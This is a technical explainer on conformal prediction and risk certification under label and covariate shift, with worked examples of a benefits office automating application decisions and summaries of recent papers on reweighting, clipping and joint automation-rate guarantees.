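If the model proposes a payment for 90.75% of new applications, e must be 95%. With more outcomes, there is one equation for each outcome the model can propose. In matrix form, the equations are C × w = q, where C holds the frequency of each pair of proposed and correct outcomes in the source, w holds the weights, and q holds the frequency of each proposed outcome in the target. The equations must have a unique solution, which they would not if the model proposed a payment equally often for both groups of applicants.

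The estimated share of applications deserving refusal can be far off even when there are plenty of new applications. The office receives 10,000 a month, but the 95% in the equation comes from only about 900 calibration cases. Mainly for that reason, the estimate could easily fall anywhere between 3% and 7% when the true share is 5%.

In tests by Podkopaev and Ramdas on simulated data and wine ratings, estimated weights restored most or all of the lost coverage. *Conformal Prediction for Molecular Properties under Label Shift* (2026) reports similar success with numerical outcomes. But when the weights are estimated, Podkopaev and Ramdas's theorem guarantees the target coverage only in the limit of unlimited data.

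Two later methods account for the estimation error. Si, Park and colleagues (2023), in *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift*, put a Clopper–Pearson interval around every number in the equations and carry the intervals through the solution. Their guarantee holds with probability 1 − delta over the samples. Li, Han and Ma (2026), in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, use the same intervals but keep every set of weights consistent with them, which gives a range never wider than the earlier method's. They then choose a threshold high enough for all of these weights, so average coverage is at least 1 − alpha − delta. In their tests with a 90% target, methods that used a single estimate of the weights had coverage below 90% under extreme shifts, while the new method stayed above 90%.

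Li and colleagues also tested their method on street images, with Singapore as the source and Boston as the target. Coverage was below 90% even with weights based on the true outcome frequencies, a sign that label shift did not hold. Their method exceeded 90%, but only because its allowance for sampling error happened to cover some of the change beyond label shift. That allowance shrinks as the samples grow, so more data would weaken this protection.

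### A separate threshold for each outcome

The office can avoid estimating weights by using Mondrian calibration with the correct outcome as the group. It doesn't know the correct outcome of a new application, so it tests each possible one, comparing the score for refusal with the scores of past refusals and the score for full payment with the scores of past full payments. Under label shift, this gives at least 90% coverage for every correct outcome and therefore for every mix of outcomes. Podkopaev and Ramdas note that the prediction sets can be larger, especially when the outcomes are hard to tell apart, and that each outcome needs enough calibration cases.

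In *Powerful batch conformal prediction for classification*, Gazin, Heller and colleagues (2025) show the difference with photographs of animals. Their 2,000 calibration images were 10% birds, 30% cats and 60% dogs, but each new batch had two birds, three cats and no dogs. They counted a batch as covered only if the prediction set contained the correct labels for all five images at once, which is stricter than covering each image separately. Over 1,000 repetitions, coverage could fall far short of the target when they calibrated on all the images together, but it met the target when they calibrated by animal.

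### Groups that overlap

An office may care about overlapping groups, such as cross-border applicants, applicants over 60 and applications that deserve refusal. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (Bairaktari, Wu and Wu, 2025) allows such groups. They can depend on both the case and its outcome. Membership can also be a probability, for example when the office has to infer from the file whether someone works abroad.

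The threshold for a possible outcome is the sum of one number for each group that the case would belong to if that outcome were correct. If the numbers are 0.55 for everyone, 0.20 for cross-border cases and 0.05 for refusals, the threshold for refusing a cross-border application is 0.80. Quantile regression finds these numbers by penalising each calibration score for its distance from its threshold. With a 90% target, the penalty is nine times as heavy for scores above the threshold as for scores below it, so about 10% of the scores in each group are above their thresholds. If the groups don't overlap, the result is essentially Mondrian calibration.

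The method approximately maintains coverage under any shift whose density ratio is a weighted sum of the group membership functions. Suppose cross-border cases become 2.5 times as common and, within every type, cases that deserve refusal become half as common relative to the others. These effects multiply, so a weighted sum of separate type and outcome groups can't reproduce the density ratio. The office needs a group for each combination of type and outcome.

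The next table compares the shifts that each method covers.

| Method | Shifts covered | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Mondrian, by type | Any mix of the types | Cases within each type |
| Group-weighted | One known mix of the types | Cases within each type |
| Label-weighted | One mix of outcomes, known or estimated | Cases with each outcome |
| Mondrian, by outcome | Any mix of outcomes | Cases with each outcome |
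| Kandinsky | Any density ratio that is a weighted sum of the group functions | Cases with the same group memberships |

Kandinsky's wider protection requires much more data. With 999 calibration cases, a delta of 10% and density ratios of up to 2.5, one term of the bound alone allows coverage to differ from 90% by 19 percentage points. With 100,000 cases, that term falls to 1.9 points. A second version of the method has a tighter bound, about 2.3 points with 999 cases and nine combinations of case type and outcome (three of each). But this bound applies only to coverage averaged over calibration sets, and this version would require the office to run a new regression for every possible outcome of every application.

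Bairaktari and colleagues tested the first version on online comments, with 16 overlapping groups defined by the people mentioned and by whether the comment was toxic. This version came closest to the target across groups when they averaged more than 500 calibration cases each. With 250 per group, separate thresholds for toxic and non-toxic comments did better. The benefits office would have only about 110 cases for each of its nine combinations.

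## Reweighting old cases to match the new caseload

Weights that depend only on the type of application don't account for changes within a type. For example, many cross-border applicants may start to work in a country whose payslips the model misreads. If the calibration set contains a few earlier applicants who worked there, the office can give them more weight. Weighted conformal prediction allows this because each calibration case's weight can depend on anything in its file. The method doesn't need the correct outcomes for new cases. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) introduced it for covariate shift.

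### A threshold that depends on the new case

The office weights each case by its density ratio. It sets the threshold from the weighted scores as it would under gradual drift, but weights the new application by its own density ratio instead of by 1. The cases up to the threshold must account for at least 1 − alpha of the total weight, and the office again treats the new application's score as infinite. The threshold can therefore differ from one application to the next.

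Suppose the office's mix of routine, self-employed and cross-border cases changes from 70/20/10 to 50/25/25. Each routine case then has a weight of 0.714, each self-employed case 1.25 and each cross-border case 2.5. The 699 routine, 200 self-employed and 100 cross-border calibration cases have a total weight of 999.3. With a 90% target, the calibration cases above the threshold can have a total weight of at most 99.3 if the new application is routine, or 97.7 if it is cross-border. The threshold may therefore be slightly higher for a cross-border application.

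An application gets an infinite threshold when its own weight is over 10% of the total. Here that happens when its kind has become more than 111 times as common. Its prediction set then contains every outcome, so the office has to refer it.

Only the relative sizes of the weights matter, because the calculation divides by their total. The office can therefore use weights that are all too large or too small by the same factor.

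### Why coverage returns

In ordinary conformal prediction, if someone shuffled the new case in among the calibration cases, each case would be equally likely to be the new one. After a covariate shift, the chance that a case is the new one is proportional to its weight. For example, with two routine files weighted 0.714 each and one cross-border file weighted 2.5, the cross-border file is the new one with probability 2.5/(0.714 + 0.714 + 2.5), or 64%.

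Tibshirani and colleagues call this property weighted exchangeability. Formally, the joint density of the cases must have the form

f(z₁, …, zₙ₊₁) = w₁(z₁) × … × wₙ₊₁(zₙ₊₁) × g(z₁, …, zₙ₊₁),

where the value of g doesn't depend on the order of the cases. Under covariate shift, every calibration case has a weight function equal to 1, and the new case has the density ratio. The probability of each correct outcome given the file is the same in the source and the target, so it becomes part of g. If the rules changed, it would not, and weights based on the files alone would be wrong. The outcome weights used for label shift rest on the same property, as Angelopoulos and colleagues note in their textbook.

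The new case's score is therefore a random draw from all the scores, with probabilities proportional to the weights. If the office knows the ratio, this score is at or below the weighted threshold with probability at least 1 − alpha, for any number of calibration cases. But coverage may be well above the target, because a single case can have a large share of the weight.

The original experiment used 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections. In each of 5,000 trials, Tibshirani and colleagues fitted a linear model on a quarter of the data, calibrated it on another quarter and tested it on the rest. They created the shift by sampling some test cases more often than others, so they knew the true ratio. With a 90% target, ordinary conformal prediction had 90.2% coverage without the shift and 82.2% with it. Weighting raised coverage to 90.8% with the true ratio and 91.0% with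 estimated ratios. The test was favourable to weighting because there were only five input variables and one of the two estimation methods, logistic regression, assumed exactly the form of shift they had created.

### What 1,000 old cases are worth

The office can use the same weights to estimate its new selective risk from old outcomes. The table uses 1,000 calibration cases for round numbers and assumes that each type has its average number of errors.

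| Type of application | Weight | Automated | Automated, weighted | Wrong | Wrong, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.714 | 665 | 475 | 6.65 | 4.75 |
| Self-employed | 1.25 | 140 | 175 | 4.2 | 5.25 |
| Cross-border | 2.5 | 40 | 100 | 4 | 10 |
| All | | 845 | 750 | 14.85 | 20 |

The weighted selective risk is 20/750, or 2.67%, the same as in the calculation by type, and the office gets this figure without checking any new decisions.

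But unequal weights make the estimate less precise. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

For the office, the effective sample size is 1,000²/1,295, or 772. Tibshirani and colleagues checked the rule in their experiment, where weighting had made coverage vary more from trial to trial. They ran the ordinary method on unshifted data with the calibration set cut to the effective sample size, and coverage varied by almost the same amount as it had with weighting.

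The rule overstates how precisely the office can estimate its error rate. Half of the weighted errors come from about four cross-border cases, so one error more or less changes the estimate a lot. The estimate's standard error is about 0.8 percentage points, roughly what the office would get from 580 labelled cases drawn from the new caseload.

More detailed weights can reduce the effective sample size even further. Suppose the share of cross-border applicants who work in the country with the difficult payslips has risen from 10% to half. Their files have gone from 1% to 12.5% of all applications, so each of the ten or so in the calibration set gets a weight of 12.5. The effective sample size falls from 772 to 416. These weights correct for a change that weights by type would miss, but they make the result depend heavily on about ten files.

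### Estimating the ratio from unlabelled files

An office can count applications by type, but it can't count every combination of income, employer, documents and country. Instead, it can train a classifier to tell old files from new ones. If the classifier gives a file probability p of being new, its estimated weight is p/(1 − p).

Suppose the classifier is trained on 1,000 old and 1,000 new files. If 100 of the old files and 250 of the new ones are cross-border, a good classifier gives a cross-border file a 71.4% chance of being new. The weight is 0.714/0.286, or 2.5. With 10,000 new files, every weight would be ten times as large, but the threshold would be the same. The old files should come from outside the calibration set, because several of the later guarantees require weights that don't depend on the calibration cases.

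The ratio is harder to estimate when files contain many variables. Tibshirani and colleagues suggest a shortcut for when the change comes entirely from one simple variable. If the mix of countries where applicants work has changed, but files from each country look the same as before, the office needs only the ratio of each country's share of new cases to its share of old cases. The office must have good reason to believe that only the mix has changed, since the shortcut ignores every other change.

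Lei and Candès showed that errors in the weights reduce average coverage by at most half the weights' average absolute error (cited in Pournaderi, 2026, *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*). If the weights average 1, this bound equals the total variation distance between the real new caseload and the one the weights describe. If the office's weights imply a mix of 60/25/15 instead of the real 50/25/25, coverage could be up to 10 percentage points below the target, and the office would estimate its selective risk at 2.1% instead of 2.67%.

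The actual loss can be much smaller, because an error in the weights matters only if it is related to the scores. If the office overestimates how many applicants have surnames beginning with M, coverage will hardly change. In one of Pournaderi's simulations, weights from logistic regression implied a caseload at a distance of 0.020 to 0.058 from the true one, but the probability of coverage changed by at most 0.005. However, an office that has only the calibration cases and its estimated weights can't measure the actual loss, because the same data could have come with a new caseload that the weights describe perfectly.

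### Clipping large weights

Large weights can let a few cases determine the threshold, even when the weights are correct. Suppose a rare kind of application grows from 0.1% to 5% of the caseload, so its weight is 50. A calibration set of 1,000 contains one such case on average and has a 37% chance of containing none. If it contained three, they would carry about 14% of the total weight, so they could determine a 90% threshold by themselves.

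Estimated weights can also be infinite. This may happen when a classifier is trained on many new files of some kind and no old ones. It happened with a random forest, one of the classifiers that Tibshirani and colleagues tested, so they limited its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99, which caps the weight at 99.

Clipping replaces every weight above a limit with the limit. The weighted cases then represent a caseload slightly different from the new one, but no single case can dominate the threshold. The next table shows this trade-off for the rare kind of application.

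| Highest weight allowed | Possible loss of coverage (points) | Effective size of 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0 | 294 |
| 25 | 2.5 | 622 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 982 |
| 1 | 4.9 | 1,000 |

The possible loss of coverage is the average amount that clipping removes from the weights. Since correct weights average 1 over the old cases, the office can calculate this loss from the clipped weights alone. With a limit of 5, the clipped weights average 0.955, so the possible loss is 0.045. The office can compensate by aiming for 94.5% coverage instead of 90%.

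Wang and Goel (2026), in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*, turn this into a method with a guarantee. They build on a technique that searches for the weight function w with the lowest value of

½ × (average of w² over old cases) − (average of w over new cases).

Apart from a constant, this is half the mean squared error of w as an estimate of the true ratio, so the search can be done without knowing that ratio. Wang and Goel consider only functions that never exceed the limit, which reduces overfitting more than clipping the weights afterwards would. They then estimate the possible loss from unlabelled old cases and raise the coverage target accordingly.

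The method guarantees coverage for most calibration sets and limits how far coverage can exceed the target. The number of cases it needs depends on the chosen limit and the complexity of the weight functions, but not on how extreme the true ratio is. In tests on simulated data and wildlife photographs, coverage was more stable than with ordinary weighting. The guarantee assumes that the true ratio is one of the functions the method considers, or close to one. Choosing the limit is also difficult, because cross-validation becomes unreliable when a few large weights dominate the result.

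### One calibration set instead of the average

Weighted conformal prediction guarantees average coverage over all the calibration sets the office might have drawn. About half of those sets give long-run coverage below the target, as they do without a shift. In Pournaderi's simulations, the share ranged from about 45% to 60%. Weighting also makes the shortfalls larger.

Pournaderi and Xiang (2024), in *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift*, showed this on four public datasets with an 80% target. The distribution of coverage across calibration sets had heavier tails with weighting than ordinary conformal prediction had without a shift. They also proved that, if no density ratio exceeds B, the probability of a miss is at most

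alpha + (√(2B × ln(4/delta)) + 2C) × √(B/n)

for a share of at least 1 − delta of calibration sets of size n. C is a constant whose value they don't give, so an office can't use the formula for a certificate. Even without the term in C, it would allow the benefits office a shortfall of 21 percentage points, with a delta of 10%.

Pournaderi's 2026 paper removes the unknown constant. The proof uses the fact that a threshold can be too low only if the calibration cases below one fixed score carry an unusually large share of the weight. A standard inequality for averages limits the probability of that. In large samples, the standard deviation of coverage is approximately

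√((alpha² × K + (1 − 2 × alpha) × M) / n).

K is the average squared weight in the source, 1.29 for the office. M is an average over new cases, where each missed case counts as its weight and every other case counts as zero. If misses are unrelated to the weights, the office's coverage has a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points with 999 calibration cases, compared with 0.95 without the shift. If all the misses are among cross-border applications, the standard deviation is 1.5 points. The models that most need reweighting are likely to be closer to the second case, because coverage falls when the caseload shifts towards cases the model predicts poorly.

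To get at least 90% coverage with 90% probability, the office can raise its target to 93.3%, the value Pournaderi's formula gives for the new mix. Without a shift, the exact calculation gives 91.2% and Pournaderi's formula gives 92.1%, so part of the extra margin comes from the formula rather than the shift.

A certificate can remain useful despite a very high ratio if few new cases have that ratio. In Pournaderi's main example, a group grows from 0.05% to 1% of cases and has a ratio of about 21. Earlier bounds treat the calibration set as if it were 21 times smaller. With a 95% coverage target, the new bound depends mainly on the 5% of new cases with the highest ratios, whose average ratio is 5.2. The new bound doesn't help the benefits office much, because a quarter of its new cases have the highest ratio.

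Some of the extra variation is unavoidable. Pournaderi proves that any method of choosing a single threshold will, for some score distributions, miss the coverage target by an amount that grows with the square root of K. The certificate also requires a known upper limit on the ratio. The highest ratio in a sample isn't enough, since a rarer kind of case could have a higher one.

### Rejection sampling

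Park and colleagues proposed another way to obtain a certificate, and Pournaderi compares it with the weighted threshold. They keep each calibration case with a probability equal to its weight divided by the highest possible weight. The benefits office would keep 28.6% of routine cases, half of the self-employed ones and every cross-border one. Out of 1,000 cases, it would keep about 200 routine, 100 self-employed and 100 cross-border cases, which matches the new 50/25/25 mix. If the weights are right, the 400 kept cases are an ordinary sample from the new caseload, and the office can apply an exact binomial bound to them.

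The method discards 600 labelled cases, and the result depends on which ones. In the example with the ratio of 21, Pournaderi ran it 300 times on the same calibration set of 5,000 cases, and coverage ranged from 93.3% to 98.8% against a target of 95%. An office would find it hard to explain to an auditor why a second run gave a different threshold.

Clipping the weights first lets rejection sampling keep more cases. With a 90% target and a delta of 5%, this combination gave the narrowest certified intervals on four public datasets with highest ratios between 7 and 58. These intervals were 8% to 51% wider than those from weighted conformal prediction without a certificate. In other simulations with 20,000 calibration cases, the weighted threshold with a raised target was usually slightly better.

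### Weighted limits on marginal and selective risk

A weighted version of conformal risk control limits marginal risk. When each decision is either right or wrong, the total weight of the calibration errors plus the weight of the new case must be no more than alpha times the total weight. With alpha at 2% and 999 calibration cases, that product is about 20. Subtracting the new case's weight leaves at most 19.3 for the errors if the new case is a routine application and 17.5 if it is a cross-border one. At the old threshold the errors weigh about 20 on average, so the office would usually have to refer a few more cases.

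The weighted marginal version of SCoRE, Bai and Jin's e-value method, makes the same decisions. The weighted selective version limits the average error per automated case in a batch. Suppose the office receives 100 applications from the new mix, and 75 score at or below a cutoff. The calibration errors plus the new case's weight can total at most about 15 instead of 20, because the 2% limit applies only to the 75 automated applications.

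Both versions hold for any number of calibration cases if the ratio is known. With estimated weights, Bai and Jin prove the limits only as the sample grows and the weights approach the true ratio. They also describe an adjustment that uses a model of each case's expected loss to balance the weights. The limits then hold in large samples if either the weights or the loss model becomes accurate. But the office can't learn from either result how large the error might be with 999 cases.

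Aldirawi and colleagues extend their method for losses that can rise with the threshold by multiplying each loss by its weight. The extended method limits the expected loss among new cases, which is marginal risk when the loss is "automated and wrong". The possible excess over alpha grows in proportion to the highest weight. For the benefits office, with 100 thresholds and 10,000 calibration cases, this excess rises from 1.8 to about 4.5 percentage points, far too much for a 2% limit. Estimated weights add a further error, and the method has no complete finite-sample guarantee for it.

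Almeida and colleagues (2025) combine weights with *Learn then Test* to get a limit that holds with high probability for one calibration set. The average of weight times loss over old cases equals the average loss over new ones, so the office can use the weighted losses to test each threshold, in an order fixed in advance. According to Pournaderi, the method controls marginal risk. The same test would work for selective risk if the office replaced the loss with A × (L − alpha), the quantity used earlier to rewrite the selective limit.

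In the example with 5,000 calibration cases and a ratio of 21, one version of this test made intervals 27% wider than they were without a certificate, compared with 10% for Pournaderi's weighted threshold and 18% for rejection sampling. Pournaderi did not test the betting version, which Almeida and colleagues prefer and which might do better. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) gives another high-probability limit on expected loss, with a margin that depends on the sum of the squared weights.

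Rejection sampling can certify either risk, because the kept cases are an ordinary sample from the new caseload. At the old threshold, the model would decide about 300 of the 400 kept cases. To certify a selective risk of at most 2% with 90% confidence, it could make at most 2 errors on those 300 cases, but the office can expect 8. The office would need a much stricter threshold or many more calibration cases.

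| Method, with a known ratio | Risk it limits | How the limit holds |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted conformal risk control | Marginal | On average over calibration sets |
| SCoRE, marginal version | Marginal | On average over calibration sets |
| SCoRE, selective version | Selective, per batch | On average over batches and calibration sets |
| Aldirawi and colleagues | Marginal | On average, with a possible excess |
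| Weighted *Learn then Test* | Marginal | For one calibration set, with probability 1 − delta |
| Rejection sampling with an exact bound | Marginal or selective | For one calibration set, with probability 1 − delta |

An office can meet any of these limits by referring every case, so *Certify or Refuse* (2026) combines selective risk control under covariate shift with a minimum automation rate.

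## Guaranteeing an automation rate together with an error rate

Suppose the benefits office has enough staff for 3,000 referrals a month. If it receives 10,000 applications that month, the model must decide at least 70% of them. A limit on selective risk doesn't guarantee this, because a very strict threshold could meet the limit and still send 9,000 applications to people. The office also needs a guaranteed minimum automation rate. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls this rate "target coverage", using "coverage" in its selective prediction sense.

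The office can either fix the automation rate and minimize the selective risk, or fix a limit on the risk and automate as much as possible. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) calls the first "bounded abstention" and the second "bounded improvement". *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Průša and Voráček, 2021) derives the best rule for each when the distribution of cases is known. In practice, an office has only samples from that distribution, and it wants to fix both the automation rate and the risk limit.

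### The largest automation rate a limit allows

A 2% limit on the error rate allows 0.02 expected errors per automated decision. A case with a 1% chance of error leaves 0.01 of that allowance for riskier cases, while a case with a 10% chance uses 0.08 left over from safer ones. To automate as many cases as possible, the office should accept them from safest to riskiest until another case would push the error rate above 2%. The table shows the result for the new mix of 50% routine, 25% self-employed and 25% cross-border applications.

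| Cases accepted | Number | Change in spare errors | Spare errors left | Automation rate so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 4,750 | +47.5 | 47.5 | 47.5% |
| Self-employed | 1,750 | −17.5 | 30 | 65% |
| Cross-border | 375 | −30 | 0 | 68.75% |

The model would then make 137.5 errors in 6,875 decisions, which is exactly 2%. A 70% minimum automation rate cannot be met within that error limit, because the model would have to decide another 125 cross-border cases, which would raise selective risk to 2.14%.

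*Certify or Refuse* gives the general formula. Order all new cases from safest to riskiest, and let r(u) be the probability of error for the case at position u, where u runs from 0 to 1. At an automation rate of c, the spare budget per incoming case is

alpha × c − ∫₀ᶜ r(u) du.

The largest possible automation rate is the highest c at which this is not negative.

The 68.75% figure assumes that the model would have an error rate of at least 10% on any group of the 2,500 applications that the office now refers, so that none are safer to automate than the cross-border cases it already automates. If the error rate on the 250 referred routine applications were 5%, the office could automate those first and reach 70.3%.

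The calculation also assumes that all automated cross-border cases are equally risky. If half of them have a 4% chance of error and half have 16%, and the score separates the two groups, the office can automate 71.4% of all cases. Coarse thresholds lower the achievable rate. If the office must automate either all 1,000 cross-border cases or none, it can automate only 65%.

### A joint certificate for an unchanged caseload

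Yu and Liu's *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* covers both promises when the caseload stays the same. It assumes independent cases from one distribution. The office first draws up a list of settings, each a pair of thresholds. One threshold decides whether the model answers, and the other controls the answer itself, such as the size of a prediction set. The method then tests each setting on the calibration cases:

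1. It averages A × (L − alpha), the quantity from the rewriting of selective risk, and adds a margin that depends on how much the values vary. The total must be zero or less.
2. It computes a Clopper–Pearson lower bound on the automation rate, which must be at least the required minimum.
3. Among the settings that pass both tests, it picks the one with the best guaranteed benefit, counting a value for each automated decision and a cost for each referral. If no setting passes, it reports that the goal is infeasible.

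With probability at least 1 − delta, any setting it returns meets both limits, and its true benefit is at least the guaranteed figure.

The theorem requires at least

32 × ln(32 × number of settings / delta) / minimum automation rate

calibration cases. For 100 settings, a delta of 10% and a 70% minimum, that is 475. However, the proof uses this condition only to show that the search will find a good setting if one exists with enough room to spare. It doesn't mean that 475 cases are enough to certify anything. With the office's 999 cases, the margin in the first test is at least 2.6 percentage points, while even a faultless model would average no lower than −2 points, so every setting would fail. Under the old mix, the more cautious thresholds described earlier automate 78.5% of applications with a selective risk of 1.15%. The office would need about 11,000 calibration cases for an even chance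 of certifying them.

Yu and Liu tested the method on photographs with a 5% risk limit, a 1% minimum and 33,000 calibration images. For three image classifiers, the highest certified automation rates were 27.5%, 80.5% and 82.9%. These rates overstate what a benefits office could automate, because an "answer" could be a wide set of possible labels, which the office would have to refer. A standard Hoeffding bound certified nothing. A better version reached the same highest rates but certified fewer settings, 7 instead of 21 for the weakest classifier.

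In a second test, a model labelled every pixel of an image, and both the risk limit and the minimum automation rate were 10%. With 4,000 calibration images, the method certified a setting in 29 of 30 random splits, with a median automation rate of 22%. All 29 settings met both limits on the test images.

The theorem doesn't cover distribution shift. When Yu and Liu tested on a newer collection of photographs, on which the classifier was 10.9 percentage points less accurate, none of the ten runs violated a limit. But ten runs are too few to rule out a violation rate as high as 26%.

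### Two tests after a shift

*Certify or Refuse*, by Liu and three other colleagues, extends the joint guarantee to covariate shift. The office has a set of labelled old cases, a set of unlabelled new files and a list of thresholds it fixed in advance. Each threshold must pass two tests.

For each labelled old case, the office multiplies A × (L − alpha) by the case's density ratio, or weight, and then averages the results. The risk test passes if an upper confidence bound on this average is at most −rho, where rho allows for errors in the weights. If the office knows the weights, rho is zero.

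To test the automation rate, the office runs the model on the unlabelled new files and calculates the share that the model would decide. A lower confidence bound on this share must be at least the required minimum. The test needs no weights, and the 10,000 files from one month are enough to estimate the share to within about one percentage point.

If several thresholds pass both tests, the method picks the one with the highest guaranteed automation rate. If none do, it certifies none and reports which test failed. More new files may help if no threshold passed the automation test. More labelled old cases may help if some thresholds passed that test but failed the risk test. Neither will help if an office asks for a 70% automation rate when the largest possible rate is 68.75%, and the office can't tell from the failure alone that this is the reason.

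### How much data the tests need

A minimum just below the largest possible rate is hard to certify, because the error budget there is almost used up. Let s be the gap between the two rates that the office needs for a certificate. Apart from constant and logarithmic factors,

s ≈ √(f/n)/k + √(f/m) + rho/k,

where f is the minimum automation rate, n is the number of labelled old cases and m is the number of unlabelled new ones. The last quantity, k, is the amount by which the error rate of the riskiest accepted cases exceeds alpha. For the office's cross-border cases, k is 10% − 2%, or 0.08.

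- **Risk, √(f/n)/k.** At a distance s below the largest possible rate, the spare budget is about k × s. The office can estimate it only to within about √(f/n), so the gap must be large enough for the budget to exceed that error.
- **Automation rate, √(f/m).** This is the sampling error in the share of new files that the model would decide.
- **Weights, rho/k.** The allowance for errors in the weights uses up part of the spare budget. Dividing by k turns that loss into a loss of automation rate.

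If the office lowers its minimum to 65%, the gap becomes 3.75 points and the spare budget becomes 0.08 × 0.0375 = 0.003, which is the 30 spare errors per 10,000 applications in the table. The first term then requires about 72,000 labelled old cases, and the second only about 460 new files. Halving the gap would quadruple both numbers.

These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates. Liu and colleagues prove that no method can work with substantially less data, but only for risk limits between 20% and 90% and minimum rates of up to 60%. With a 2% limit, errors are rare, so the risk estimate varies less and the first term may overstate how much data is needed. In their main simulation, the number of labelled cases needed grew almost exactly in proportion to 1/s², as the formula predicts.

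### Why an unknown density ratio can defeat every method

Liu and colleagues prove that the office cannot guarantee both rates just by knowing that no kind of case has become more than, say, twice as common, however many cases it collects.

The old cases show which kinds of application the model gets wrong, and the new files show which kinds have become more common. The selective risk on the new files depends on whether the kinds that have become more common are the ones the model gets wrong. The office can check this only if it sees the same kinds in both samples.

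Suppose that applicants come from a huge number of small employers, grouped in pairs. In each pair, the model handles one employer's payslips well and the other's badly. One employer's applications have become 1.5 times as common and the other's half as common. Either the badly handled employer has grown in every pair, or the well handled one has. With enough pairs, almost no pair appears in both samples, so the office's data look nearly the same in either case.

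In the proof, the risk limit and the minimum automation rate are both 50%. The largest possible automation rate is 75% in the favourable world and 43.75% in the unfavourable one. A method that usually certified the favourable world would also certify the unfavourable one too often, so a valid method must often withhold certification in both. More data would help for any fixed number of employers, but for every sample size, some larger number of employers makes the method fail.

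The office therefore has to assume something about the weights. In the practical version of *Certify or Refuse*, the office divides cases into groups in advance and assumes that the density ratio is constant within each group. The groups must also separate the cases that each threshold automates from those it refers, so grouping by the three application types alone is not enough. Dividing each type into ten score bands would give 30 groups.

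If the ratio varies within a group, the guarantee can fail, and the unlabelled files can't show by how much. When Liu and colleagues simulated this case, the method issued false certificates.

### An audit of 1,024 settings

Liu and colleagues compared six methods in 1,024 simulated settings, covering four strengths of shift, with delta set to 5% and at least 1,000 runs per setting. A violation occurs when a method certifies a threshold that breaks the risk limit or falls short of the minimum automation rate. The last column counts the settings in which violations were significantly too frequent after correcting for multiple tests.

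| Method | Settings certified | Violations | Settings with too many violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Certify or Refuse*, known weights | 583 | 0 | 0 |
| *Certify or Refuse*, estimated weights | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Certificate without a minimum automation rate | 112 | 107,157 | 108 |
| Weighted conformal prediction | 40 | 60,469 | 40 |
| Estimates used without safety margins | 1,024 | 190,914 | 662 |
| Protection against the worst possible weights | 0 | 0 | 0 |

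The third and fourth methods don't guarantee a minimum automation rate, so their violations don't contradict their guarantees. The violations do show that an office can't treat such a guarantee as covering both the automation rate and the error rate. The fifth method always gave an answer, and that answer was wrong in about 18% of runs.

The two versions of the method in *Certify or Refuse* needed very different amounts of data. In one setting, the version with known weights began to certify at 4,096 cases and always certified at 16,384. The version with estimated weights began at 524,288 and always certified at 1,048,576. The two versions also differ in other details, so estimating the weights may account for only part of this gap.

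Having more groups also makes certification harder. With about a million cases, the method certified in every run with 4 groups, in 72% of runs with 8, and in none with 16 or more. Given about four million cases, it could certify with 32 groups but not with 64.

### A refusal in question answering

Liu and colleagues also tried the method on real data. The old cases came from SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages, and the new ones from NewsQA, which asks about news articles. The goal was to answer at least 60% of the new questions with at most 10% of the answers wrong. The method refused in all 1,000 runs for each of the two language models tested, Llama-3-8B and the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

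They then used the correct answers to 4,212 new questions to estimate the highest automation rate each model could have reached. At a 10% error limit, this was about 5% for Llama and 21% for DeepSeek. Even at a 20% limit, DeepSeek reached only 52.5%, so the refusals were justified.

Using the estimates without safety margins would have misled an operator. This method indicated success in 99.9% of the Llama runs, all incorrectly, with an average of 27.8% of answers wrong. It indicated success in only one DeepSeek run, also incorrectly.

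### What 8 out of 1,024 means in practice

A refusal by the method is weak evidence that a goal is impossible. With known weights, the method certified 583 settings without a violation, so the goal was attainable in all of them. With estimated weights, it certified only 8 settings, so it refused in at least 575 of those 583. The 8 is not a general success rate, because it depends on which settings Liu and colleagues simulated.

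An office using estimated weights could obtain a certificate if it had few groups, a wide gap and a lot of data. In a separate simulation with four groups and a gap of 20 points, the method always certified when it had 262,144 labelled old cases and as many new files. To have that many labelled cases, the benefits office would need the correct outcomes for more than two years of applications.

This office could not reach even a modest goal. Suppose it lowers the minimum automation rate to 60% and automates only routine and self-employed applications, which gives an automation rate of 65% and a selective risk of 1.54%. With known weights, a delta of 10% and only this threshold rule to test, it would need about 20,000 labelled old cases for a 50% chance of passing the risk test. If it estimated the weights using 10,000 new files, the allowance for weighting errors would exceed 3 percentage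 points, while the spare budget is 0.3 points.

That allowance is so large because it covers the possibility that the model gets every misweighted case wrong. But the office's error rates for these two types are 1% and 3%, so a small mistake in their shares would barely change the overall risk. A method that used these error rates might certify far more often.

For now, an office that must guarantee both rates after a shift should plan for certification to fail. It could accept a lower automation rate or a higher error limit, or improve the model on the riskiest cases it needs to automate. It could also obtain correct outcomes for a random sample of new cases, and then apply the joint certificate for an unchanged caseload to that sample without weights.

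## When the population includes groups absent from calibration

Suppose a new protection scheme brings refugees to the benefits office with kinds of papers that no earlier applicant had. Refugees file 1,000 of the 10,000 monthly applications, and the other 9,000 have the same mix of types as before. The model is confident about most of the refugees' files but often gets them wrong.

| Applicants | Received | Automated | Referred | Wrong automated decisions |
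|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar types | 9,000 | 7,605 (84.5%) | 1,395 | 133.7 (1.76%) |
| Refugees | 1,000 | 800 (80%) | 200 | 120 (15%) |
| All | 10,000 | 8,405 (84.1%) | 1,595 | 253.7 (3.02%) |

Selective risk rises from 1.76% to 3.02%, while the automation rate barely changes. The office would see only 45 more referrals a month. At these error rates, the office would exceed its 2% limit once refugees made up about 2% of applications.

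Reweighting can't correct the office's risk estimate. The refugees' density ratio is 10% divided by zero, because the calibration set contains no refugees to weight. The old cases carry no information about errors on the new papers under any weighting. With correct weights for the familiar types, the estimate would still be 1.76%.

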